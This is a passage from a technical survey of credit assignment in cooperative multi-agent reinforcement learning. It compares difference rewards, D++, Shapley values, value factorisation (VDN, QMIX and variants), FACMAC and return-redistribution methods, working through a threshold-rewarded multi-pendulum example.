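Dr.Reinforce also has a serious weakness in tasks like pendulum swing-up, because it replaces only the current action and leaves the state unchanged. A torque hardly changes the reward on the step when the agent applies it, so the difference is almost always zero. On later steps, the rod is higher because of the earlier push, but that height affects both terms of the difference and cancels. The agent therefore gets almost no credit for the pushes that raised the rod.

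This conflicts with a result in the paper, where Castellini and colleagues argue that subtracting the averages leaves the expected policy update unchanged when agents observe the full state. Their proof treats the later averages as independent of the present action, which is true only if the action does not affect later states. They identify a similar problem when agents observe only part of the state, where each agent's history contains its own earlier actions.

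Their StarCraft II experiments may show this short-sightedness. Dr.Reinforce with a learned reward network usually did at least as well as the alternatives, but COMA did better on a map with many exploding enemies. The researchers suggest that Dr.Reinforce favoured immediate damage over actions that would help win the battle. For pendulums, COMA's use of long-term return works better if its critic can learn to estimate it.

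### Three pendulums

To see how these methods handle a threshold reward, suppose each of three agents makes one choice, to leave its rod up or down. The table gives the difference reward with "down" as the default. It also gives the averaged version, for agents that each have a 10% chance of leaving their rod up.

| Rods up | Team reward | Difference reward: agent with rod up | Difference reward: agent with rod down | Averaged version: agent with rod up | Averaged version: agent with rod down |
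|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | n/a | 4.5 | n/a |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | n/a | 0 |

When all three rods are up, every agent gets full credit, because lowering any one rod would have lost the whole reward.

With two rods up, the third agent could have earned the team a reward of 5 by raising its own. It had a 10% chance of doing so, so the average reward over its choices was 0.5, and the actual reward of zero was 0.5 lower. Its two successful teammates get no credit, because the reward would still have been zero if either had lowered its rod. They get the same credit as if they had failed.

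When only one rod is up, no agent could have changed the reward alone, so no agent gets a signal, whatever the default. A default of "up" would give the failing agent −5 when two rods are up, but every agent would still get 0 when only one is up.

Counterfactual credit therefore removes noise from teammates but creates no signal where the threshold reward is flat. The one-step example from Lowe and colleagues shows how little this helps. In that game, the team earns 1 only if all N agents choose 1, and each does so half the time. With the averaged version, an agent gets a useful update whenever all its *teammates* choose 1, whatever it chooses itself. The chance of this is 1/2^(N−1), and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes

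1/√(2^(N−1) − 1)

which is the ratio for a team with one fewer agent and no counterfactual credit. A team of ten needs 511 samples instead of 1,023 to bring the ratio to 1. If each of three agents has a 6.4% chance of success, the number falls only from about 3,900 to 3,400.

A critic that predicts future rewards can provide credit in some cases where the immediate reward is zero. When two rods are up and the third agent will probably raise its own soon, letting a rod fall would lose the team future rewards. COMA can credit the two successful agents for avoiding that loss. But the credit is small if the third agent rarely succeeds, and before the first joint success the critic has been trained only on rewards of zero.

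In the rover experiment by Rockefeller and colleagues, the difference reward helped only once a curriculum had made successes common, which is consistent with the table. Zerbel and Tumer similarly note in *The Power of Suggestion* that rewards tuned to individual agents still depend on the team discovering good joint actions by chance.

### Paying agents for being useful if others joined

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, changed the question to deal with these zeros. Their method adds imaginary copies of an agent and checks whether the team would then succeed. With n copies, agent i's reward is

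D++ᵢ(n) = [R(with n copies of agent i added) − R] / n

The algorithm starts with one copy of the agent and adds more until the reward is no longer zero. Dividing by the number of copies, n, gives the agent a smaller reward if it would have needed more help. Because the copies may add nothing once enough real agents are present, the algorithm also calculates the ordinary difference reward and uses whichever is higher.

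For the pendulums, suppose the shared reward is 5 when at least three rods are up. Adding copies of an agent helps reach three only if that agent's rod is up, because the copies' rods are in the same position.

| Rods up | Team reward | Difference reward: agent with rod up | Copies needed | D++: agent with rod up | D++: agent with rod down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | n/a |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
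| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | n/a | No number is enough | n/a | 0 |

Every agent with an upright rod now gets a reward, whatever its teammates do. If the rods' angles are random, each agent receives one on 6.4% of steps instead of 0.026%.

The original threshold rule requires *all* angles to be below 0.2, so adding upright rods would not help while one real rod was still down. D++ therefore needs either a rule that counts successes or imaginary partners that replace failing agents.

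More generally, the designer must be able to calculate the reward for situations that never happened, so a record of past rewards is not enough. The calculation takes several evaluations per agent at every step. For the pendulums, a designer who can do this can also reward each agent for its own rod, which is simpler and has almost the same effect. D++ is more useful in the rover task, where being near a point of interest is valuable only if enough other rovers could join.

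Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 rovers and 10 points, requiring first three and then six rovers at each point. They also tested it with teams of nine rovers, where each point required a particular mix of rover types. D++ performed better than both the team reward and the ordinary difference reward. Their plots for the mixed teams compare the methods by how many times each calculated the team reward, which is fair because D++ calculates it more often at each step.

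D++ lacks the guarantee that makes difference rewards safe. In the earlier example of three pendulums on one light cart, raising the third rod shakes the other two down. Under D++, two agents with upright rods each earn 5 per step, and they would earn the same with all three up. They therefore gain nothing from the third agent's attempt and lose reward while their own rods are down. The attempt would be worthwhile under the real team reward, so the designer should switch back to that reward, or to the difference reward, once joint successes are common.

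Copies of an agent are also poor partners if the task needs different skills. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer) lets each rover learn which types of partner to imagine. The algorithm keeps a probability for each type and raises it when imagining that type produces a reward. It samples from these probabilities, so it still tries other types occasionally. In tests with 10 rovers and 18 points, most of which needed suitable rovers to arrive together, imagining copies of the agent failed to produce coordination. Learning which partners to imagine did over 40% better than choosing them at random, and still worked well with 15 types.

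A team without the reward formula can train a neural network to predict the reward, but if the network has seen only zeros, it will predict zero for the imaginary partners too. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The method adds some of that uncertainty to the predicted reward, which gives a rover near a point of interest a bonus for situations the team has not yet tried. The bonus shrinks with the uncertainty as the team gathers experience. The method worked much better than a neural network when each point needed three rovers, and kept its advantage up to nine. Because the bonus depends on how unfamiliar a situation is, it can send rovers towards points that turn out to be worthless.

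### Shapley values

The difference reward removes one agent from the complete team. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, considers every order in which the agents could have joined. It starts with nobody, adds the agents one at a time and records how much the reward rises when agent i joins. The average over all orders is that agent's credit. Han, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control*, give the equivalent formula

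Σ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum covers every group C that excludes agent i, |C| is the group's size, n is the size of the team and v is the reward that a group would earn.

Three pendulum agents can join a group in six orders. If all their rods are up, the reward stays at 0 until the last agent joins, then rises to 5. Each agent joins last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is one third of 5, or about 1.67. Likewise, each agent in a team of n gets 1/n of the reward. If one rod is down, every group earns 0, so every agent's Shapley value is 0.

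When a reward requires the whole team, each agent's Shapley value is the team reward divided by n, the number of agents. Calculating it is a waste of effort, since dividing every reward by the same number only changes its scale.

The Shapley value is more informative than the difference reward when the team has spare members. Suppose a task needs three successful agents and four succeed. Removing any one of them still leaves enough, so each gets a difference reward of zero, but the Shapley value gives each a quarter of the team's reward. Useful agents can therefore get credit even when none is essential, which may discourage them from becoming lazy.

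The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because a team of n agents has 2^n possible groups, which is 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Sampling a few random orders takes less computation but can be very noisy. For example, if a threshold reward requires every agent, each sampled order assigns the whole reward to whichever agent joined last.

Han and colleagues applied Shapley values and similar measures to simulated walking robots, with a separate agent for each joint. To estimate the reward a group of joints would receive without the others, they replaced the others' actions with a default. A critic alone gave inaccurate estimates for these unusual combinations, so they also trained a model to predict the robot's movement and reward. Agents trained with the resulting credit got higher rewards from less experience than agents trained with a shared advantage.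 The robots received a graded reward for moving well, so the results do not show that Shapley values help a team find a rare reward.

### Adding a shaping reward

Potential-based shaping can supply the early guidance that difference rewards lack. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined them by giving each agent

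Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. The shaping leaves the equilibria of the difference rewards unchanged. For the pendulums, an energy-based potential could guide each rod upward while the difference reward handled teammates' noise.

In a one-step test, 100 agents each chose one of five beach sections for the day. A section with x agents was worth x × e^(−x/7) to the team, which is highest at seven agents. A twentieth agent lowered a section's value from 1.26 to 1.15, so that agent's difference reward was −0.11, although the section's value was still positive.

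Agents with the combined reward settled on a good arrangement up to 23.8 times faster than agents with difference rewards alone. But the potential assigned each agent to a particular section, with seven agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, which is the best arrangement for this problem. The 23.8-fold speedup is therefore for a case where the designer already knows where each agent should go, and a less specific potential would probably help less.

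Using the team reward without agent i as that agent's potential requires no knowledge of the solution. In the beach task, this improved on the plain team reward but not on the hand-designed potential. This potential would not help a pendulum agent swing up its rod, because it depends only on the other rods.

### Agents that act in turn

When agents act in sequence, changing one agent's action changes what the later agents do. For example, a planner for a software team affects the final program through the code that its teammates write from the plan. A comparison that changes the plan but keeps their code fixed would miss most of that effect.

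*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts counterfactual credit to this situation. The algorithm collects a batch of team attempts, each with one reward, and fits a simple model that predicts the reward as a sum of one number for each agent's action. To credit an agent, it keeps the earlier actions fixed and samples imaginary actions from the later agents' policies. It then compares the predicted reward after the agent's real action with the average prediction over that agent's alternatives. The agents must generate extra actions, but the algorithm needs no extra reward evaluations or neural-network critic.

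The researchers first used small decision problems where they could calculate the exact credit. With 16 agents, COSAC's squared error was about a thirtieth of the error from giving everyone the team reward. But more accurate credit did not always improve learning. With two agents, the team reward did slightly better, with an average shortfall from the best result of 0.116, compared with 0.125 for COSAC. With ten agents, COSAC did better, with a shortfall of 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the team reward.

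A sum of separate terms, one per agent, is a poor model of a threshold reward when successes are rare. Suppose three agents succeed independently and the reward requires all three to succeed. The best such sum accounts for 90% of the variation in the reward when each agent succeeds 90% of the time, 43% when each succeeds half the time, and only 1% when each succeeds 6.4% of the time. If every reward in the batch is zero, the model gives every agent zero credit.

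Adding terms for pairs of actions can help. In a two-agent game whose reward depended entirely on the combination of actions, COSAC's shortfall was 0.144 with separate terms, worse than the 0.104 with the team reward. Adding pair terms reduced it to 0.084. The number of terms grows quickly if the model must cover larger groups.

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of language models. In one experiment, four small models answered science questions in turn and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. Teams trained with COSAC averaged 0.721 over training and finished at 0.910, while teams trained on the shared reward averaged 0.663 and finished at 0.838. When the reward instead depended on individual correctness, teams trained on the shared reward finished slightly higher, at 0.922 compared with 0.903 for COSAC.

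In the other experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote programs together, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, from 0.133 to 0.052. However, one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in the average score. Without that task, the reduction was 24%, and COSAC did better on four tasks, did worse on four and tied on at least one. The final reward was the same in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the main benefit was faster learning on some tasks.

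COSAC assumes that each agent acts once, in a fixed order. The pendulum agents act together 200 times per episode, so the method does not apply to them without further work.

A more direct approach is to change one message and replay the rest of the team's work. This makes fewer assumptions about the reward, but each replay requires another reward evaluation. Deshmukh and colleagues compared COSAC with C3, a method of this kind, using the same number of evaluations for each. With ten agents, C3's shortfall was 0.273, because it used much of its evaluation budget on replays and made fewer updates. Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, and C3 was the only one that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for individual messages.

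### Free-riding in teams of language models

Researchers who train language-model teams often call the lazy-agent problem free-riding. Suppose one model, the Thinker, writes reasoning that a second, the Solver, uses to answer a mathematics problem. If the Solver could have answered correctly without that reasoning, a shared reward still reinforces it, even if it was useless.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, address this with a method called CCPO. It also asks the Solver to answer without the Thinker's message, and bases the Thinker's credit on

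(score of the team's answer) − (score of the Solver's answer alone)

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a Thinker gets +1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, 0 if its message makes no difference, and −1 if it misleads a Solver that would otherwise have been right. The Solver needs a different rule, because removing it would leave no answer to score. Its signal combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets working alone.

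This removes the reward for free-riding, but it has the same limit as the pendulum table. If the problem is so hard that the Solver fails with or without help, the Thinker gets zero reward even for partly useful reasoning.

Li and colleagues trained four pairs of models on mathematics problems and compared CCPO against a shared reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests.

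| Model used for both roles | MATH500: shared reward | MATH500: CCPO | AMC23: shared reward | AMC23: CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, between 5 and 11 more correct answers out of 500. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could explain much of the difference. The changes on AMC23 are larger, but some scores rose and others fell. With another training algorithm, CCPO lowered the MATH500 score of a fifth model, Olmo 3 7B, from 87.0% to 84.4%. CCPO also used extra answer checks, and the researchers did not give training with the shared reward an equal amount of computation.

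They also tested whether the trained Solvers still used the Thinkers' messages. Removing the Thinker reduced MATH500 accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5 7B. The Thinkers contributed something, although the Solvers alone could answer most of the problems that the teams solved.

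## Splitting the team's value among the agents

Value factorisation builds the split into the value estimate itself, without the extra calculation that counterfactual methods need to find each agent's contribution. The algorithm learns one value function per agent and combines them into an estimate of the team's return. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value under its own function.

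These methods extend Q-learning. A single Q-learning agent estimates the return Q(s, a) that will follow each action a in state s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one to explore. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the possible actions a′ in the next state s′. In a team, it runs over joint actions, which soon become too many to compare.

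The team's best joint action is easy to find if it always consists of each agent's own best action. Researchers call this the individual-global-max condition. When it holds, each agent can compare only its own actions, without knowing anything about its teammates.

### Adding up the agents' values

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues proposed as a cure for lazy agents, meet the condition with a sum:

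Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(τ_N, a_N)

As before, τᵢ is agent i's history. The sum is largest when every term is largest, so the agents can choose separately.

No agent has a reward of its own, so the algorithm compares Q_tot with the target y and adjusts every agent's function to reduce the error. Suppose two pendulum agents share a reward of 1 for each upright rod, all values start at zero, and each correction moves both agents' values by a quarter of the error. On the first sample, agent 1's rod is up and agent 2's is down. The reward is 1 and the prediction was 0, so agent 1's value for "up" and agent 2's value for "down" both rise to 0.25, which gives agent 2 credit for its teammate's success.

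On the next sample, both rods are down and the reward is 0. The prediction was 0.25, all of it from agent 2, so both agents' values for "down" fall by 0.0625, which begins to remove the credit agent 2 did not earn. After enough samples, "up" is worth 1 more than "down" for each agent, because no other split fits all four combinations.

Only the differences among an agent's own values are meaningful. Adding 3 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 3 from all of another's leaves the total unchanged, so an engineer can't treat a single agent's value as its expected reward.

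Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN in mazes where each of the two agents saw only the small area around it. VDN did much better than independent learners or a central controller, especially when the agents also shared network weights.

### A more flexible combination

A sum of the agents' values can estimate the team's value poorly even when it leads the agents to the best choice. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. If every combination is weighted equally, the best-fitting sum predicts −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. The agents still choose B, but in a longer task the algorithm would use 6.5 instead of 8 in the target for the previous step, and the error would spread to earlier steps.

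Their algorithm, QMIX, replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes the agents' values as inputs and outputs Q_tot. Its weights are never negative, so

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

If an agent switches to an action with a higher value under its own function, the total rises or stays the same. A total with this property is called monotonic in the agents' values. So when every agent takes its highest-valued action, no other joint action can have a higher total.

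Other networks generate the mixing weights from the full state and take absolute values to keep them non-negative. Generating the weights from the state lets the total depend on the state in any way. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, the total could only rise with it.

As in VDN, the only training signal is the error in Q_tot, but the mixing network no longer divides the correction equally. Each agent's value changes in proportion to ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ. If that slope is 2 for one agent and 0.5 for another in the current state, the first agent's value changes four times as much. After training, engineers discard the mixing network and keep the agents' value functions.

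### What factorisation can do with a threshold reward

Consider again the one-step game from Lowe and colleagues, with the two choices renamed "up" and "down". The team earns 1 if all n agents choose "up" and 0 otherwise. If the data contain every combination equally often, the best additive fit gives each agent a preference for "up" equal to the average reward when it chooses "up" minus the average when it chooses "down". The second average is zero. The first is the chance that all the teammates choose "up", so the preference is

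2^−(n−1)

| Agents | Each agent's preference for "up" | Additive estimate when all choose "up" (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The preference always favors the correct action, so even the simple sum is enough to solve the game. But the preference shrinks as the team grows. If the agents choose "up" with probability p instead of one half, the preference is p^(n−1), the same product of the teammates' success probabilities that weakens the policy gradient.

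The team also underestimates the value of success, which could slow learning in a task with many steps. For a success worth 1, a team of ten would pass back an estimate of only 0.011 to the step before. The estimate improves as the agents improve, because successes then make up more of the data. At p = 0.9, a team of three would estimate 0.97.

A monotonic mixing function can represent the game exactly. Give each agent a value of 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", and let

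Q_tot = max(0, Q₁ + … + Q_n − (n − 1))

This function is 1 when everyone chooses "up" and 0 otherwise, and it never falls when an agent's value rises. A large enough QMIX mixing network can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

A team that fails to learn from a pure threshold reward therefore lacks data, and a more expressive mixing network will not help. Until the first success, every target is zero, so QMIX gets no more signal favoring "up" than VDN does. The same should hold for the multi-pendulum task, because raising a rod never makes the +5 less likely as long as the pendulums stand on separate bases.

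### When a failed attempt costs something

Penalties change this. In the ten-agent game, a penalty of 0.003 for choosing "up" would reverse the additive preference, although the team would still gain 0.97 if every agent chose "up". A matrix that Ma and colleagues published alongside their pendulum experiments shows the problem more clearly. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the team receives the amount shown.

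| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or −5.3, while B and C each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3, or −4. An agent that judges its actions by these averages will avoid A, even though the best outcome is for both agents to choose A. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. An action that gives a high reward only when the partner chooses the right action looks worse than a safe one, because the agent averages over everything its partner tries.

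A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than 37.5% of the time. A random partner chooses it 33% of the time, so the agents start slightly below that threshold and then choose A even less often. Once both favour B and choose at random on only a tenth of their turns, the average reward is −11.3 for A and −0.4 for B.

Ma and colleagues trained QMIX on this matrix with every combination of actions equally common. It estimated about −8.05 for every combination that included A, even the one worth 8, and about 0 for the rest. The estimate of about −8 is the average of the single 8 and the four −12s. When the researchers turned the values into probabilities, both agents chose A only 1% of the time. When each agent knew the other's choice in advance, they chose A together 76% of the time. Pendulum agents choose their torques at the same moment, so they could not know each other's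 choices in advance.

A monotonic function cannot represent the matrix, because an agent's best action depends on what its partner does, but this usual explanation does not fully account for the failure. QMIX's estimates have a total squared error of about 320. A monotonic function that gives 8 to A–A and −6 to everything else has an error of only 288 and leads both agents to choose A, which is the right choice, but training did not find it. If the reward for A–A were 6 instead of 8, a fit that ranks A last would have the lower error (259, compared with 288), and even perfect training would fail.

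Redundant agents can also expose the limits of VDN and QMIX, as Bhustali and colleagues show with a game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component. Suppose the team loses 10 if neither agent repairs, and each repair costs 1. One repair is best, so each agent should repair only if the other doesn't. VDN's best additive fit favours repair for both agents, which costs the team 2 instead of 1. QMIX's best monotonic fit gives one repair and two repairs the same value, so it doesn't favour the single repair either.

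### Giving good combinations more weight

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the monotonic mixing network but weights its errors unequally. It trains a second, unrestricted critic on joint actions. When fitting the mixing network to this critic, it gives full weight to joint actions that look promising and a smaller weight, α, to the others. One version treats a joint action as promising if the mixing network currently underestimates it.

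If A–A in the matrix above has full weight and the other combinations have weight α = 0.1, the estimates that QMIX learned have a weighted error of about 262, compared with 29 for the fit that ranks A first. Rashid and colleagues prove that there is always an α that ranks the right joint action first, provided that the critic is accurate. Their method also solved a hunting task with penalties that QMIX had failed to solve.

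Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the proof leaves a gap. They define stable points as joint actions that a learner will stay with once it has chosen them. For Weighted QMIX, they give a game in which the best joint action is not stable for any α. The two results can probably both be right because several joint actions can tie for the highest total. The best one is among them, but the agents' own values may select another.

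Tao and colleagues also examine two methods that can represent any value function meeting the individual-global-max condition. QPLEX applies the monotonic restriction only to differences in value between actions. It keeps the best joint action once found, but it can also stay with some inferior ones. ResQ adds a correction that can only lower the values of actions other than the current choice. Its only stable point is the best joint action, but the stability is weak, so the learner may find that action and then move away from it.

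QTRAN, an older method, learns an unrestricted team value and uses penalties to keep a sum of agent values consistent with it. It can solve small matrix games, but several groups have found that it does badly in StarCraft combat.

### Removing the restriction or searching in rounds

The simplest remedy is to let the mixing weights be negative. Hu, Cui and colleagues did this in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), using a version of the matrix with a prize of 12. Their mixing network reproduced all nine payoffs, and both agents' own values favoured A, one agent's by 7.4 to −4.0 and the other's by 8.1 to −4.3. Standard QMIX estimated the payoff for A–A as −12.

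This is surprising, because an unrestricted network could also fit every payoff while the agents' own values favoured B. Hu and colleagues prove that such fits are unstable when the agents mostly take the actions they rate highest. A small disturbance then moves the learner away from the bad fit, and it keeps moving until the agents' own choices form the team's best joint action. With uniformly random exploration, bad fits lack this instability, so the learner can stay in one.

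Their proof covers a single decision with known payoffs and a network that already fits them perfectly. A real team has to discover the payoffs first. If both agents favour B and explore on a tenth of their turns, they try A–A once in 900 attempts on average, so they still face the search problem.

The method also did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on hard StarCraft and football tasks, with five runs each. But in those tests, Hu and colleagues also added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and changed the training target to use the next joint action the team actually took. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of removing the restriction.

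Tao and colleagues search in rounds instead. In the first round, the agents choose a joint action as usual. The algorithm then subtracts the value of that choice from every payoff, replaces negative results with zero, and lets the agents choose again. Suppose the agents first settle on B–B, which is worth 0 in the 3×3 matrix. In the second round, A–A is worth 8 and everything else 0. Without the penalties, this is a pure threshold game, which a monotonic mixing network can represent. The agents stop when a round brings no improvement.

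In a hunting task, eight agents had to work in groups of at least two to catch prey, and were penalized for trying alone. All the methods worked when the penalty was zero. As it rose to 5, agents trained with the older methods learned never to attempt a catch, and the multi-round method did best. The multi-round method was also the best or nearly the best in six StarCraft scenarios, compared with three for QMIX and one each for QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX.

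The method was still limited when rewards were rare. Tao and colleagues generated one-step games in which the agents had to agree on an action and were heavily penalized if they did not. With three agents and five actions, one joint action in 25 had a positive payoff, and the method always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions, only one in 4,096 had a positive payoff. The method outperformed the others there, but the rewards were too sparse for it to succeed reliably.

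The method has another drawback for teams that cannot communicate. Each agent's network takes the whole team's previous choice as an input, and a joint critic decides when to stop. A trained team would have to exchange this information before every action, which gives up much of the benefit of decentralised execution.

### Continuous torques

All these methods compare the actions in a list, but a pendulum's torque can be any number between −2 and 2. An engineer can give the agents a few fixed torques to choose from, which is probably enough for swinging the pendulum up but rather coarse for balancing it. Otherwise, each agent has to search for its best torque or learn a separate policy that outputs one.

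Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) tried both in *FACMAC*. Their search method, COMIX, uses QMIX's mixing network and finds each agent's action by sampling. It draws 64 actions from a bell curve, keeps the six that the agent's own function rates highest, fits a new curve to those six and repeats the process once. Each agent can search alone because Q_tot is monotonic.

FACMAC gives every agent a policy network and uses the factored value only as a critic. It is similar to MADDPG, but its critic combines one value per agent instead of feeding all the agents' observations and actions into a single network. Because the policies supply the actions, there is no need to find the actions that maximise the critic, so the mixing network does not have to be monotonic.

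FACMAC also changes the policy update. When MADDPG updates one agent, it takes the teammates' actions from stored experience, which may be long out of date. This can lead to relative overgeneralisation, because the agent adapts to how its teammates used to behave. FACMAC takes every agent's action from the current policies and updates all the policies together.

Peng and colleagues tested this change in a game where the reward rises only along a narrow diagonal path, so both agents must increase their actions together. Ordinary MADDPG soon got stuck, while MADDPG with the new update found the best actions. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to optimising all the actions jointly. But a smooth critic's slope with respect to the joint action is made up of the same one-agent slopes that MADDPG uses, so the fresh actions and the shared policy network may explain more of the difference.

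FACMAC outperformed MADDPG in continuous hunting tasks with three, six and nine agents, and on simulated robots whose joints were divided among agents. With six or nine hunters, the MADDPG agents mostly learned to chase one another. COMIX did about as well as FACMAC on these tasks, which suggests that factoring the value mattered more than how the agents chose their actions.

No form of mixing was best on every task. A plain sum performed better than the monotonic network as the hunting team grew, but much worse on a ten-agent swimming robot. The unrestricted network solved a hunting task with penalties on which the monotonic network and MADDPG learned nothing useful. On the harder StarCraft maps, it did significantly worse than the monotonic network. This conflicts with the results of Hu and colleagues, although their exploration bonus and different training target may explain the difference.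 For pendulums on separate bases, a monotonic critic seems the better first choice, since nothing in the reward justifies a less restricted one.

A critic can be factored among the agents and still give them all the same learning signal. *Value-Decomposition Multi-Agent Actor-Critics* (Su, Adams and Beling, 2020) splits the value of the *state* among the agents, using either a sum or a monotonic network, but every agent's policy still receives the same advantage, as in MAPPO. The split can make the critic easier to learn, but when one agent tips over its rod, the others are still penalized for it.

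### Learning only from the best joint actions

A newer method addresses that shared blame directly. Wang, Deng and Ren (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition*, train each agent's policy with the cross-entropy method introduced earlier. For each stored situation, the algorithm does the following:

1. It samples 20 joint actions from policies that it keeps deliberately varied.
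2. It scores each one with a monotonic factored critic.
3. It keeps the top 10%, which is two joint actions.
4. It makes each agent's part of those two joint actions more likely.

If one pendulum agent chooses a bad torque, the algorithm usually discards that joint action at step 3, without making the teammates' good torques less likely.

The samples are imaginary, so they need no extra episodes. This makes good use of a rare success, but only after the critic has learned from one. Suppose the critic has learned the threshold game perfectly and each agent chooses "up" half the time. With three agents, 20 samples include the successful combination 93% of the time. With ten agents, they include it only 2% of the time, and otherwise all 20 tie at zero.

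Wang and colleagues compared their method with FACMAC and MADDPG in the continuous hunting task, with teams of three, six and nine agents. Their method got higher rewards and learned faster at every team size, and its lead grew as teams got larger. In nine StarCraft scenarios, it matched or beat six other methods that train policies with critics. Replacing the monotonic network with a weighted sum made little difference in the easier scenarios but hurt performance with nine hunters and on the hardest StarCraft maps.

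These results come from three runs per task, and in the hunting task the comparison covered only methods with public code. The penalties were also mild, since the team earned 10 for a joint catch and lost 1 for a solo attempt. An attempt was therefore worthwhile even if a partner was close enough only 9% of the time. That threshold is 37.5% in the 3×3 matrix, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle it. Performance also depended on the cut-off at step 3, because keeping fewer samples makes learning less stable and keeping more reintroduces bad actions.

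All these methods gather new experience as they learn. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the first systematic study of *non-linear* mixing when the only data are recordings of a team. It examines how to keep critics that use this mixing stable.

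## Spreading a final outcome over time steps and agents

Suppose the pendulum team is rewarded only at the end of an episode, with 1 if all three rods stayed upright for the last two seconds (40 steps) and 0 otherwise. By then the agents have chosen 600 torques, and this one number is all they have to learn from. Discounting makes this harder. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Ma and colleagues used, a reward of 1 on the last step is worth only about 0.00004 at the first, so a designer who rewards only the final outcome needs a factor much closer to 1.

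Value factorisation divides credit among the agents, but the algorithm still has to determine which time steps mattered. Return redistribution addresses this by replacing the single final reward with a learned reward for every step.

### Rewards that add up to the outcome

A model takes in a recorded episode and outputs one reward per step. Training adjusts the model to reduce

(R − Σ r̂ₜ)²

where R is the real outcome and r̂ₜ is the learned reward at step t. The agents then train on the learned rewards with an ordinary algorithm.

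RUDDER, an early single-agent method, predicts the final outcome after every step and rewards the agent by the change in the prediction. If a well-timed push raises the predicted chance of success from 10% to 40%, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.3. If the agent later drops the rod and the prediction falls back to 10%, it receives a reward of −0.3.

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended redistribution to teams with a method called AREL. AREL's network relates each agent's observation first to that agent's earlier observations and then to its teammates' observations. Many sets of rewards can add up to the same total, and a network that retains information from the whole episode could assign the entire outcome to the last step. AREL therefore penalises rewards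 that vary a lot from step to step. The penalty needs tuning, because the agents did much worse when it was zero or very large.

AREL did better than three other redistribution methods in simple movement tasks with 15 agents. In StarCraft combat, it had the highest win rate on two maps and was roughly tied for the highest on a third. But it produces one reward per step for the whole team, so a second method, such as QMIX, still has to divide the credit among the agents.

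In *STAS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also divided each step's reward among the agents, using approximate Shapley values. Their network estimates what an agent adds to a smaller group by masking out some of its teammates. They assume the outcome is roughly a sum over time steps, as it is when the score counts defeated enemies. This assumption fits a threshold outcome poorly. If the three rods stay up for 39 of the last 40 steps, a model that assigns 1/40 to each good step predicts 0.975, but the team receives 0.

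### Dividing the outcome into shares

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, set each agent's reward at each step to

agent's share × step's share × R

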